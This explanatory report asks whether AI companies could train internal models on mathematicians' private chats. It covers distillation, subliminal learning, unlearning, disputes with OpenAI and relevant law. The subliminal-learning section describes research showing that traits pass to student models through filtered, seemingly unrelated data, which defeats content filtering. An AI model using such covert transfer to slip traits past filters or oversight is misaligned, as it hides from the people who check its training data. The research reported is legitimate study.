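Paraphrasing also makes the source harder to recognize. Barbero and colleagues describe a model that reproduced a training problem with the same question and solution but different multiple-choice options. The two texts scored 0.986 out of 1 when compared by meaning, but 0.699 when compared by characters, which is below the usual threshold of 0.9 for counting a text as memorized. Across their experiments, character matching missed at least nine-tenths of the training data they could extract. A search for the mathematician's sentences could likewise fail to show that a model was trained on rewritten versions of them. Data lineage, meaning the company's records of which data went into which dataset and checkpoint, would be better evidence.

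### Looking up stored conversations

A model can also use the drafts without being trained on them. If the company stores old conversations, software can search them while the model works on the conjecture and add the closest matches to the model's prompt. The model can then read the key lemma in full, even if it would have memorized little of it from training. Its weights do not change, and it loses the lemma when the session ends unless it saves notes. The evidence would be search logs and records of the prompt, if the company keeps them.

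Accessing a user's data is different from training on it, so a company can truthfully deny the first while leaving open whether the data helped train its models. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account of how its internal model resolved that problem. OpenAI said that it had accessed no specific user data to do so, but that it could not rule out, though it thought it unlikely, that de-identified data from two mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models.

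### From an internal teacher to a public student

A company could technically keep a pledge that covers only released models and still use an internal model trained on the drafts as the teacher for its next public chatbot. The chatbot can train on the teacher's text or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which contain more information than the text alone.

Distillation can transfer a model's ability without transferring most of the text it memorized. Borkar and colleagues compared students distilled from a larger teacher with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same texts without a teacher. In two of three model families, the student closed about 78% of the gap between the ordinary model and the teacher in predicting new text; in the third, Pythia, about 19%. The Pythia teacher could reproduce 1,955 texts that the ordinary model could not, and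 the student could reproduce only 18 of those. This is bad for the mathematician because the public model might gain some of the teacher's skill without memorizing any of the sentences that would show where that skill came from.

Borkar's student models had trained on the same texts as their teachers, however, whereas the chatbot would never see the drafts. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) tested a closer case in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*. They trained student models on only some of the examples that a teacher had memorized, using the teacher's probabilities for each answer. The students also did better than chance on the examples they had not seen, and in some cases got all of them right. Information about unseen training data therefore reached the students, although the networks were tiny and the tasks artificial.

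Ordinary generated text can also pass on a teacher model's training. Barbero and colleagues trained a base model on examples they had extracted from a post-trained model. It performed about as well on most benchmarks as a model trained on the original dataset, but was clearly worse at following instructions. They concluded that distilling a model can amount to training indirectly on its data.

### Subliminal learning

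The company might try to prevent this by removing anything related to the drafts from the teacher's output. Experiments suggest that such filtering can fail because of subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data that appears unrelated to the trait.

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything else. A student model trained on the remaining lists began naming the owl as its favorite animal. This worked when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

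Researchers have since disagreed about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student model named wolves 50.4% of the time when it had the same background instructions as in training, but 12.9% without them, close to the 8.9% of an untrained model.

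*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected part of this result by tuning the learning rate, which controls how large each training adjustment is, separately for each setup. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest LoRA add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for one whose weights were all trained. More varied data strengthened the effect, and training all the weights required orders of magnitude more data than training a small add-on. This data requirement is a weak safeguard against an AI company, which can generate as much data as it wants.

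Transfer depends heavily on the teacher and student sharing a base model, though a shared base may not be strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students and compared them with control students whose teachers had no favorite animal. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students favored the target animal more than any control did, by a median of 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training data, 19% did, by a median of 0.8 points. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo models. This dependence on a shared base gives the mathematician little protection, because a company can easily build its internal teacher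 and public student from the same one.

A favorite animal is also much simpler than a proof technique, so Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills transfer in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher on 39,600 letter-counting examples, had it answer unrelated instructions, and removed prompts and answers that mentioned counting or spelling. Training a student on 11,000 of the remaining answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the teacher scored 95.2%. A student from a different model family did not improve meaningfully.

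In a harder test, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a randomly generated neural network, a task no model could have encountered before. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in those outputs, and the student's explained 38%. A simple linear formula explained 27%, so the student had learned some of the more complex pattern. It did so only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities. Training on the teacher's text taught it the answer format and nothing else useful.

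Dubiński and colleagues present these results as evidence that such transfer is possible and do not claim that it matters in commercial training. A company that wants its public model to be good at mathematics would rarely depend on hidden signals to pass on proof techniques. It would have the teacher write proofs and train the student on them. The subliminal experiments matter mainly for a company that tries to keep its promise by filtering, because they show that a dataset that looks clean can still carry something the teacher learned.

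### What de-identification and deletion leave behind

De-identification does not prevent any of this. Replacing the mathematician's name with a blank changes a few tokens in a draft of perhaps many thousands. The model is still trained to predict every definition, lemma and inference, so the training adjustments are almost the same. De-identified conversations are also harder to trace, which may be one reason OpenAI could not rule out that the two mathematicians' data had helped.

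A model can even retain information about the people who wrote its training data. Verhoeven and colleagues found that one reward model had memorized a trait shared by a group of raters, most of whom had joined in a separate recruitment wave aimed at less educated people. The model received only prompts and answers, with no field for education or recruitment date. It learned the trait from what these people asked and which answers they preferred. A specialist's unusual notation or choice of problem might be just as recognizable.

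Deleting a conversation is more useful, but mostly before the company has used it. The weights are the combined result of adjustments from an enormous number of texts, with no entry for the drafts that someone could erase. Deleting the source file does not reverse the adjustments, just as burning a textbook does not make its readers forget it. What deletion achieves depends on how the company used the drafts:

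| Use of the drafts | What deletion can prevent | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training | Use in future training runs | The changes to the weights |
| Ratings, tasks and rewards | Further use of the stored chats | The reward model, separately stored tasks, and any model trained with them |
| Private tests | Future tests, if the company also deletes its test copies | The checkpoint or method it already chose |
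| Summaries and synthetic examples | New rewrites of the original | Existing rewrites, unless the company can trace them, and models trained on them |
| Retrieval | Any later lookup, if the search store is also cleared | Answers and notes the model has already produced |

Traces in the weights may fade if the company keeps training on other text, as the early insertions in *Hubble* did, but the mathematician cannot count on that. Unless a court or regulator orders the company to delete the model itself, the company can go on using it.

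Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data without training the whole model again. Most methods adjust the weights so that the model performs worse on the unwanted material and about as well as before on everything else. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concluded that early results show selective forgetting is possible, but that current methods are immature. Researchers still cannot guarantee that a model has forgotten something, and most methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models. Checking the result is also difficult. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, cites work by Haokun Chen and colleagues showing that one proposed auditing method, soft-token attacks, is unreliable. A proof technique is especially hard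 to remove because it overlaps with published mathematics that the model should keep. The dependable alternative is to return to a checkpoint from before the company used the drafts and retrain without them, which is expensive and requires the company to know when it first used them.

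## What have the disputes between mathematicians and OpenAI shown?

No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained a model on a mathematician's private work and then used the model to reach a result first. Mathematicians have raised the possibility in three disputes since January 2025, and each time only OpenAI had the records that could settle the question. Its answers varied widely in how much they covered, and it gave reasons for only some of them.

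### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original, unpublished problems that it had paid mathematicians to write. The collection of open problems with the same name came later. Epoch AI had to keep the benchmark secret because a model trained on the solutions can score well without being able to do the mathematics.

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI revised its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's funding. Some contributors learned of the funding only in January 2025, through an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that a contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction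 of the problems and solutions.

The only restriction on training that Besiroglu mentioned was a "verbal agreement". His words became the title of a discussion thread elsewhere, *we have a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used*. One commenter there pointed out that a company can game a test without training on it, because people who run a test routinely start to fit their work to its results. The agreement, as Besiroglu described it, covered only training, so it would have left OpenAI free to use the problems to choose between checkpoints.

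OpenAI's own account covered more than the agreement did. Nat McAleese, a researcher there, said the company had not trained on the problems or on anything derived from or inspired by them, and had not used them to guide o3's development. As evidence, he said that OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after it froze o3's training data and had looked at the scores only after choosing which checkpoint to announce. The contributors could not check those dates, but someone with access to OpenAI's download logs and training records could have.

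Epoch AI's own safeguard was a held-out set of problems whose solutions it would not give to OpenAI. If OpenAI had trained a model on the solutions it did have, the model should do noticeably better on those problems than on the held-out ones. In January 2025, Epoch AI was still preparing this set. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. Epoch AI later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that OpenAI would receive only the questions for 50 of them. Giving OpenAI the questions makes the comparison somewhat weaker, since a company could pay someone to solve them.

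Besiroglu conceded that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about OpenAI. He said Epoch would try to tell future contributors from the start who was paying, who would have access to the problems and how they would use them. A participant in a forum for users of the proof checker Lean suggested that mathematicians build open benchmarks without non-disclosure agreements (Lean community, 2025). Contributors could then discuss the work freely, but any company could train on the problems.

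The contributors had written their problems to test AI, and Epoch AI had paid them, but they had no say in an agreement between two organizations about their work. They also had less to lose than a mathematician with an unfinished proof, because they already knew the answers.

### Andreas Thom and the non-sofic group

Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, had given OpenAI nothing except his conversations with ChatGPT. On August 1, 2026, the company announced that its Astra model had settled ten open problems, including one in Thom's field, whether every group is sofic. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. The question had been open for about 27 years when Astra found a group that is not sofic.

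Astra's proof connects two published theorems, according to the Rényi Institute in Budapest, where Thom's collaborator Gábor Kun works. Kun had proved that finite graphs approximating a group with Kazhdan's property (T), a rigidity condition, split into separate expanders after a negligible change. Expanders are networks that are hard to cut in two. Kun and Thom then showed that a good approximation on a single expander severely restricts any group that commutes with the original one. Astra's new step was to match up the separate expanders and extract a single approximation to which the Kun–Thom theorem applies. A carefully chosen copy of Thompson's group V violates the theorem's restriction, so the approximation cannot exist.

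In the months before the announcement, Thom and a colleague in Dresden had been discussing "the expander matching problem" and extensions of Thom's work with Kun in conversations with ChatGPT. Shortly after the announcement, Thom emailed two OpenAI researchers, Mark Sellke and Sébastien Bubeck. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes the email, in which he asked "if that was part of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process". Sellke answered, "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

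Thom published the exchange in September, after OpenAI had admitted in the Navier–Stokes dispute that it could not rule out that de-identified user data had helped. He concluded that Sellke's denial must have covered only access during the proof, since OpenAI was now separating access from training as his email had done. He called the answer "materially misleading" and, in hindsight, "plainly dishonest". The Verge's *Mathematicians want proof OpenAI didn’t use their work* and heise online (2026) reported his complaint.

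The evidence is not strong enough to support the charge of dishonesty. Sellke may have known that OpenAI had collected Astra's training data before the conversations, in which case his answer would have been correct on both points. He may also have read the question carelessly. But his one-sentence answer gave no reason, so readers cannot tell whether he based his denial on training records or on an assumption. McAleese's answer about FrontierMath was much more useful because it included a sequence of events that someone could verify.

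Thom switched off the model training setting on June 29, 33 days before the announcement, but this did not withdraw what he had typed in the spring. Whether those earlier chats could have been used to train Astra depends on when OpenAI stopped adding data to the model, which the company has not disclosed. His setting also would not have covered anything his colleague typed into a separate account.

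Thom's best evidence is the overlap in subject matter. The phrase in his email closely resembles the Rényi Institute's description of the only new step in the proof. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that he was also surprised Astra had taken this route, because most researchers thought methods from quantum games were more promising.

However, the published theorems could have led Astra to the same problem. Kun's theorem produces many expanders and the Kun–Thom theorem needs one, so anyone who tries to combine them has to get from many to one. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* traces the key step to ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019, and Thom co-wrote the later one. It is also less surprising for a system that can try many routes with little effort to take an unpopular one than for a researcher who must choose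 one for the next three years. Better evidence would be an unusual construction that appears in both the chats and the proof but nowhere in the literature. Thom could look for one without OpenAI's help by comparing his saved conversations with the manuscript.

Thom has not claimed to have proof. He asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial, including the settings on his account, the datasets and checkpoints involved, and what "de-identified data" means in practice. As of September 10, OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts. It may not have a complete answer. Scientific American found that OpenAI's first press release seemed to overlook the recent papers the proof depended on. If the company had trouble identifying the published sources of its model's ideas, it would probably have more trouble identifying private ones.

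### Tristan Buckmaster, Levent Alpöge and the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether it can "blow up", with speeds growing without limit in finite time. The official formulation has four versions, labelled A to D. Proving A or B would show that the flow always stays smooth, while proving C or D would show that it can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it.

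Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had been working on such forced blowups for about a year, extending an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had published. According to Scientific American, progress was slow until August 15, 2026, when Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that the Euler equations, a simpler version without friction, can blow up under a smooth force. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex throughout, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex.

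In early September, OpenAI staff told Buckmaster that an internal model had produced a forced blowup for the full Navier–Stokes equations. He asked whether the model had trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. According to his statement, which Willison quotes, the staff said the model had not looked at users' data, but they did not answer when he asked again about training.

OpenAI responded publicly on September 8, saying that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It added a sentence that Thom later seized on: "While unlikely, we cannot rule out that de-identified data" from the pair's usage had helped improve its models. *your data never left your computer* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said OpenAI uses feedback and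 de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and Codex, and that every company with a language model does the same.

What OpenAI's admission means depends on the pair's account settings, which are not public. If they had personal accounts with training on, OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on their drafts. If they had opted out or used a business account, the admission would suggest that excluded data can still reach models, perhaps through feedback or in some derived form. Buckmaster paid for his group's tools from his own research funds, but a researcher can buy either a personal or a business account that way.

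A day later, OpenAI gave the New York Times a firmer statement, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reproduces. OpenAI said "categorically" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training. This rules out much more than the first statement because it covers every route by which a prompt could shape a model, including through derived data. But it applies to only one person, one product and about nine weeks. It does not cover Alpöge's prompts, any conversations in ChatGPT, or the first ten months of the project.

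On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) asked why OpenAI had named such a specific period, and how it could now be certain of something it had recently been unable to rule out. OpenAI's two statements are compatible if it is still unsure only about older conversations. OpenAI may have stopped adding user data to the model in early July, or Buckmaster's settings may have changed around then. A cutoff would have applied to every user, including Alpöge, so OpenAI could have announced it without discussing anyone's account. It has not published a cutoff date or the result of an account check.

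In these statements, OpenAI answered as though its promises covered the unreleased internal model, which fits the wording of its terms. It did not argue that they applied only to released models. The mathematicians' difficulty was that, although the promise was broad enough on paper, they could not find out what had happened under it.

Buckmaster himself wrote, "I do not know whether our data was used," and "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

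### Which conversations could have reached the model?

OpenAI began training the internal model on August 28, 13 days after the pair's breakthrough, and launched the mathematical effort on September 1. During the effort, it moved its agents to a further trained version of the model, on a date it has not given. The agents finished the proof on September 5. A conversation could have influenced the proof through training only if OpenAI processed it in time to train one of these versions on it.

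| Conversations | Models they could have reached before the proof | What OpenAI has said about them |
|---|---|---|
| About September 2025 to early July 2026 | The internal model from its first day, or an older model used to build it | Help from de-identified data is unlikely but possible |
| Early July to August 27 | The same, if OpenAI turned chats into training data within weeks | Buckmaster's Codex prompts had no influence |
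| August 28 to September 5 | Only checkpoints saved after the conversation, perhaps including the newer version | Buckmaster's Codex prompts had no influence |
| After September 5 | None | Not relevant to the proof |

The August 28 date rules out less than it seems to. By September 1 the model was performing well enough that OpenAI set it to work on the Millennium problems. A company could hardly train a leading model from scratch in four days, so this one almost certainly started from an existing model and would have kept anything that model had learned from user data. The new training may also have used reward models or synthetic examples that OpenAI had made months earlier.

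To train on the August 15 proof before the effort began, OpenAI would have had to collect and filter the session, remove the account details, select it and train on it within 17 days. The newer checkpoint would have allowed a few more days. A company that trains a model continuously could do this, particularly if it turns conversations into tasks automatically, but it would have to move fast. OpenAI's categorical denial also covers Buckmaster's prompts from this period. If Alpöge put the same proof into Codex from his own account, the denial does not strictly cover that copy, although a general cutoff in July would exclude it.

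The conversations from before July are the most likely to have been in the model's training data. They would have contained the pair's general approach and many failed attempts, but not the August breakthrough. They may also have been more repetitive than an ordinary document, because people who draft a proof for ten months keep returning to the same lemmas. Repetition would make the material easier for a model to retain, and removing exact duplicates would not remove successive drafts of a lemma.

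These dates do not matter if the model could look up the sessions while it worked. The only public evidence that it could not is OpenAI's denial. OpenAI's agents could read a cached copy of the internet, but the pair had not yet posted their work online.

### What else could explain the result?

A rumor explains the timing better than training does. OpenAI says it started on September 1 because it had heard that two Millennium problems had been solved, and that it later realized the rumor was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was "curious if ours could do it too", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumor of a flaw can now be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. A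 company that believes current models can solve a problem has much more reason to spend millions of dollars on it.

The rumor's contents are less clear. Buckmaster says OpenAI staff eventually agreed that they had sent the first prompt after information about the pair's work reached the company. If OpenAI heard only that someone had solved a famous problem, it had a reason to try but no method. If the information included the idea of using a force, it would have been a mathematical hint. Even then, the hint would have leaked through people, which a promise about training data does not cover.

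OpenAI's account of its prompts suggests that it did not need the hint. It assigned all four official versions of the problem to different groups of agents, and versions C and D explicitly allow a force. An agent told to prove either of those would have considered forced blowups anyway. The agents could also have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers in the cached internet. Buckmaster credits those two with the basic idea, so a proof that resembles his may simply draw on the same papers.

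The two sides also disagree about how similar the proofs are. OpenAI says they "differ significantly", and Altman wrote that the approaches "appear to be different". But Scientific American reports that OpenAI solved the Euler problem by entirely different means and followed a method similar to the pair's for the full Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's most specific example of a difference is the Euler result, which is not the one that made the headlines.

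The Euler result is still good evidence of what the model could do without the drafts. OpenAI's agents proved a blowup with no outside force, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved one with a force. The unforced result is stronger, because it also gives a forced blowup with the force set to zero. The pair's sessions did not contain the unforced result, so the agents cannot have copied it from them. OpenAI then gave the Euler solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, who could plausibly have used it to reach the final proof without the pair's work.

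The search was also very large. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and the work on Navier–Stokes alone used about 130 billion tokens. Those tokens would have cost about $6.5 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which Willison used to estimate the cost of the whole effort. With that much computation, agents can try many approaches and discard nearly all of them.

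The results that OpenAI released in October make independent discovery even more plausible. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the 372 results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, at a very roughly estimated cost of $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI is unlikely to have had a useful private draft for each of those problems. A model that solves hundreds of open problems will also solve some that ChatGPT users are working on, even if it learned nothing from those users. More coincidences like Thom's are therefore likely, and a few of them will look very suspicious.

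These arguments make it less likely that OpenAI needed anyone's conversations, but the conversations could still have made a difference. A model that could find a proof by itself may find it sooner if earlier training made it slightly more likely to try one approach. For Navier–Stokes, the rumor, the published papers and the scale of the search together explain everything known about the result, and training on the pair's sessions would be at most a contributing cause. The non-sofic group is harder to judge because, although published work explains the route well, OpenAI has not released the dates of Astra's training. Nobody outside the company can therefore rule out that Astra was trained even on the conversations Thom had in the weeks before he opted out.

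Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, argued in *A Modest Proposal* that mathematicians should demand to know which agents and training data OpenAI had used for Navier–Stokes, what prompts it had given and when. OpenAI has described the agents and the timing in some detail, and it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge the prompts. In October it published the prompts for only ten of its proofs, according to Leech and colleagues. Prompts can show whether a person steered the model toward a method, but not whether the model had already learned the method from someone's drafts. Training records could show that, but OpenAI has not published them.

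## Does the law restrict training when the model stays inside the company?

The law can restrict training, and keeping the model internal rarely changes that. A company can break a contract, deceive consumers, violate data protection rules, misuse a trade secret or infringe copyright without offering the resulting model to anyone. But these laws mostly protect money, privacy or the wording of a text, and no law directly protects the mathematician's interest in publishing a proof first.

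| Area of law | Does release matter? | Who can bring a case | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Only if the promise makes it matter | The person or organization that made the contract | A broken promise and, for damages, a loss it caused |
| Deception (US) | Not in itself | The Federal Trade Commission; under state laws, attorneys general and some consumers | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something they care about |
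| Data protection (EU) | Rarely | Regulators and the people the data is about | Use of personal data without a legal basis or for an incompatible purpose |
| Trade secrets | No | The owner of the secret | A valuable secret, reasonable efforts to protect it, and wrongful acquisition, use or disclosure |
| Copyright (US) | Not for the copying, but possibly for the fair use defense | The copyright owner | Copying of the author's expression, after which the company must justify it |

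### Contract

Courts start with the ordinary meaning of a promise's words, so OpenAI or Anthropic would struggle to argue that "our models" covers only products. Anthropic would find this even harder because its former privacy policy mentioned "internal generative models". The outcome for a promise about "our services" would depend on the rest of the clause, such as OpenAI's list of permitted purposes.

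If the promise covers only "publicly available models", the mathematician would probably lose. American courts read a duty of good faith into every contract, and the mathematician could argue that the company breached it by taking away the main benefit of its promise. But courts seldom use this duty to override explicit wording.

A mathematician might recover little money even for a clear breach, because the consumer terms cap liability and courts require a plaintiff to show a loss with reasonable certainty. A lost prize, such as the $1 million the Clay Mathematics Institute offers for each Millennium problem, would be easier to value than lost credit, but the cap would still apply. Courts occasionally make a party that deliberately broke a contract hand over its profits instead, but a company that publishes a theorem for free may have none. A court order to stop using the drafts would help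 more, if the mathematician learned of the breach in time to ask for one.

OpenAI's consumer terms also send most disputes with US users to private arbitration and rule out class actions, unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account. The US Supreme Court has generally upheld such clauses since *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). A class action would let thousands of users share the cost of lawyers and technical experts, which one user with a $100 claim can't pay for alone.

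Even when the damages are small, a lawsuit can help the plaintiff get evidence. If the court rejects the company's first attempt to have the complaint dismissed, the plaintiff can demand relevant documents, which might include the training records that Thom and Buckmaster could not get. To reach that stage, the plaintiff has to show that a breach is plausible, and a resemblance that could also come from published papers may not be enough. Arbitrators usually allow narrower document requests than courts do.

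### Deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Only the FTC can enforce it, although many states have similar laws. The FTC does not have to show that a company intended to mislead anyone.

Deception law is the most promising way to challenge a pledge that covers only released models, because a statement can be literally true and still mislead. Someone who reads "we do not train our publicly available models on your data" may well conclude that the company does not train any model on their data. The FTC could then argue that the company deceived them by leaving out its internal models. The FTC has not publicly brought such a case.

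In January 2024, FTC staff warned companies that sell access to AI models that they may be liable if they promise not to use customer data for secret purposes, such as training, and then do so, "be it directly or through workarounds". The warning covered promises in advertising and online marketplaces as well as in contracts. Staff added that a company that appropriates "competitively significant information" from business customers may also break the ban on unfair methods of competition. That resembles the mathematician's complaint, but it concerns firms competing in a market, and a race to prove a theorem may not count as that kind of competition.

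A month later, the FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) addressed quiet changes to terms of service. A business that collects data under one set of commitments "cannot then unilaterally renege" on them, as quoted in Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024). The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024) connected the warning to earlier cases against Gateway Learning and the genetic testing company 1Health.io, which had both loosened their privacy policies after collecting people's information. The firm concluded that companies need users' active consent before they apply a significant change to old data. If a company that now promises not to train "our models" later narrowed this to released models, it could not simply apply the new wording to drafts it already had.

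The FTC has since changed course on much of its AI guidance. Under its current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, it has withdrawn many of the positions its staff published on its blog, according to Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026). Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* reported that the agency had removed at least three AI posts. The two warnings about data promises seem to still be available. The January one was still on the FTC's website in July 2026, and the agency's technology blog still listed the February one in May. Neither was ever binding, but they explain how staff read Section 5, and the law itself has not changed.

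### Orders to delete a model

The FTC's case against Everalbum shows how far the agency can go. Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app that about 12 million people had installed. In February 2017 it added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them, and it turned on face recognition for everyone. From July 2018, Everalbum told users on a help page that by turning on face recognition they were allowing the company to use their face data. But according to the complaint in *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc.*, only users in Texas, Illinois, Washington and the European Union had any choice about face recognition until April 2019. Everalbum also told people that deactivating their accounts would delete their photos, but it kept the photos until at least October 2019.

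Meanwhile Everalbum was developing its own face recognition technology. It extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to make four training sets. It tested and discarded the technology trained on the first two sets, and sent the technology trained on the third to a US standards agency for accuracy testing. It used the technology trained on the fourth set in the Ever app and sold it to businesses for purposes such as access control. The users' faces in the fourth set came only from people who had turned on face recognition or agreed to it in a pop-up message.

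The FTC's two charges concerned Everalbum's face recognition setting and its failure to delete photos, not training. But the settlement required Everalbum to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" using its users' biometric information. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021), in *FTC Breaks New Ground on Retention of Intellectual Property and Data*, thought this was the first time the FTC had required a company to delete such work. The settlement's definition of what had to be deleted has no exception for unreleased models, so it would have covered the abandoned experiments if Everalbum still had copies. The FTC's summary of the settlement also doesn't exempt the model trained on faces from users who had agreed to face recognition. Everalbum paid no damages or penalty (Akin Gump, *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*).

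The FTC used the same remedy in later cases. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled allegations that they had collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. They agreed to pay $1.5 million, destroy any algorithms derived from the data within 90 days, and confirm the destruction in a sworn statement. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete photos it had collected through face recognition, along with algorithms "or other products" developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

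These companies could replace their models fairly cheaply. A leading language model costs far more to replace, and millions of people may have contributed to its training data. Under the wording of the Everalbum order, a single draft in that data would be enough to require deleting the model. The FTC would probably hesitate to go that far over one person's conversations, and might instead order the company to delete the drafts and not use them again.

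The FTC has also become less keen on deletion in general. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms "the more extreme measures", according to Hughes and Whitford's *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (2026). The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which it accused of breaking its own privacy policy by giving nearly three million users' photos to an outside company. OkCupid paid no fine and did not have to delete anything. The recipient, the AI company Clarifai, later told the FTC that it had deleted the photos and the models it trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing.

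The FTC still brings cases over plainly broken promises. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC's OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* describes the OkCupid complaint as traditional deception law, not an attempt to stretch that law to cover AI. Unfairness claims are harder now. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FTC has set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, partly because it found no evidence of substantial injury to consumers. A mathematician would find a broken promise easier to show than a substantial injury.

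### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any processing of personal data, including storing and using it. A company that trains a model on an identifiable person's conversations is processing their data even if it never releases the model. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, issued Opinion 28/2024 on AI models in December 2024. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* explains that the Board's term "development" includes every stage before deployment.

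A company needs a legal basis for this processing. If it does not ask for consent, it usually relies on legitimate interests, which requires passing a three-step test. The company must have a lawful and specific interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The third step depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect. The Board's criteria for this include whether the data was public, what the service is and the person's relationship with the company, according to SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models*. Someone who has turned training off would hardly expect the company to train a research model on their unpublished proof. A user who left it on after reading a clear notice has a weaker argument that the training was unexpected.

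The GDPR's purpose limitation rule also bars a company from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. Training a theorem-proving model on chats collected to provide a writing assistant might break this rule. However, the GDPR generally treats scientific research as a compatible purpose if the company takes suitable precautions, and a company could argue that its internal model is for research. The Board's Opinion does not help with this argument because, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes, it does not cover compatibility of purposes.

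Once trained, a model may fall outside the GDPR more easily if only employees can use it. The Board said that models trained on personal data do not always count as anonymous, because someone might be able to extract the data, but it accepted that a regulator could reach a different conclusion about an internal model than about a public one. The company still needs a legal basis for the training itself. If the training was unlawful, regulators can impose fines, temporarily restrict processing or order the company to erase the data, according to A&O Shearman.

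For the mathematician, the GDPR's main weakness is that it covers only personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's highest court held that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data because they reflect the candidate's knowledge and reasoning. By the same logic, a draft stored under the mathematician's account probably is too. But the theorem in the draft is about groups or fluids, not the mathematician. Once a company has removed the link to the author so thoroughly that nobody could reasonably restore it, the GDPR no longer covers the theorem, so a mathematician who wants to object has to do so before then.

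EU law may soon favor AI companies more. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that includes a new GDPR article on AI. The article would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train, test and validate AI systems, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed on their own version of the package on October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

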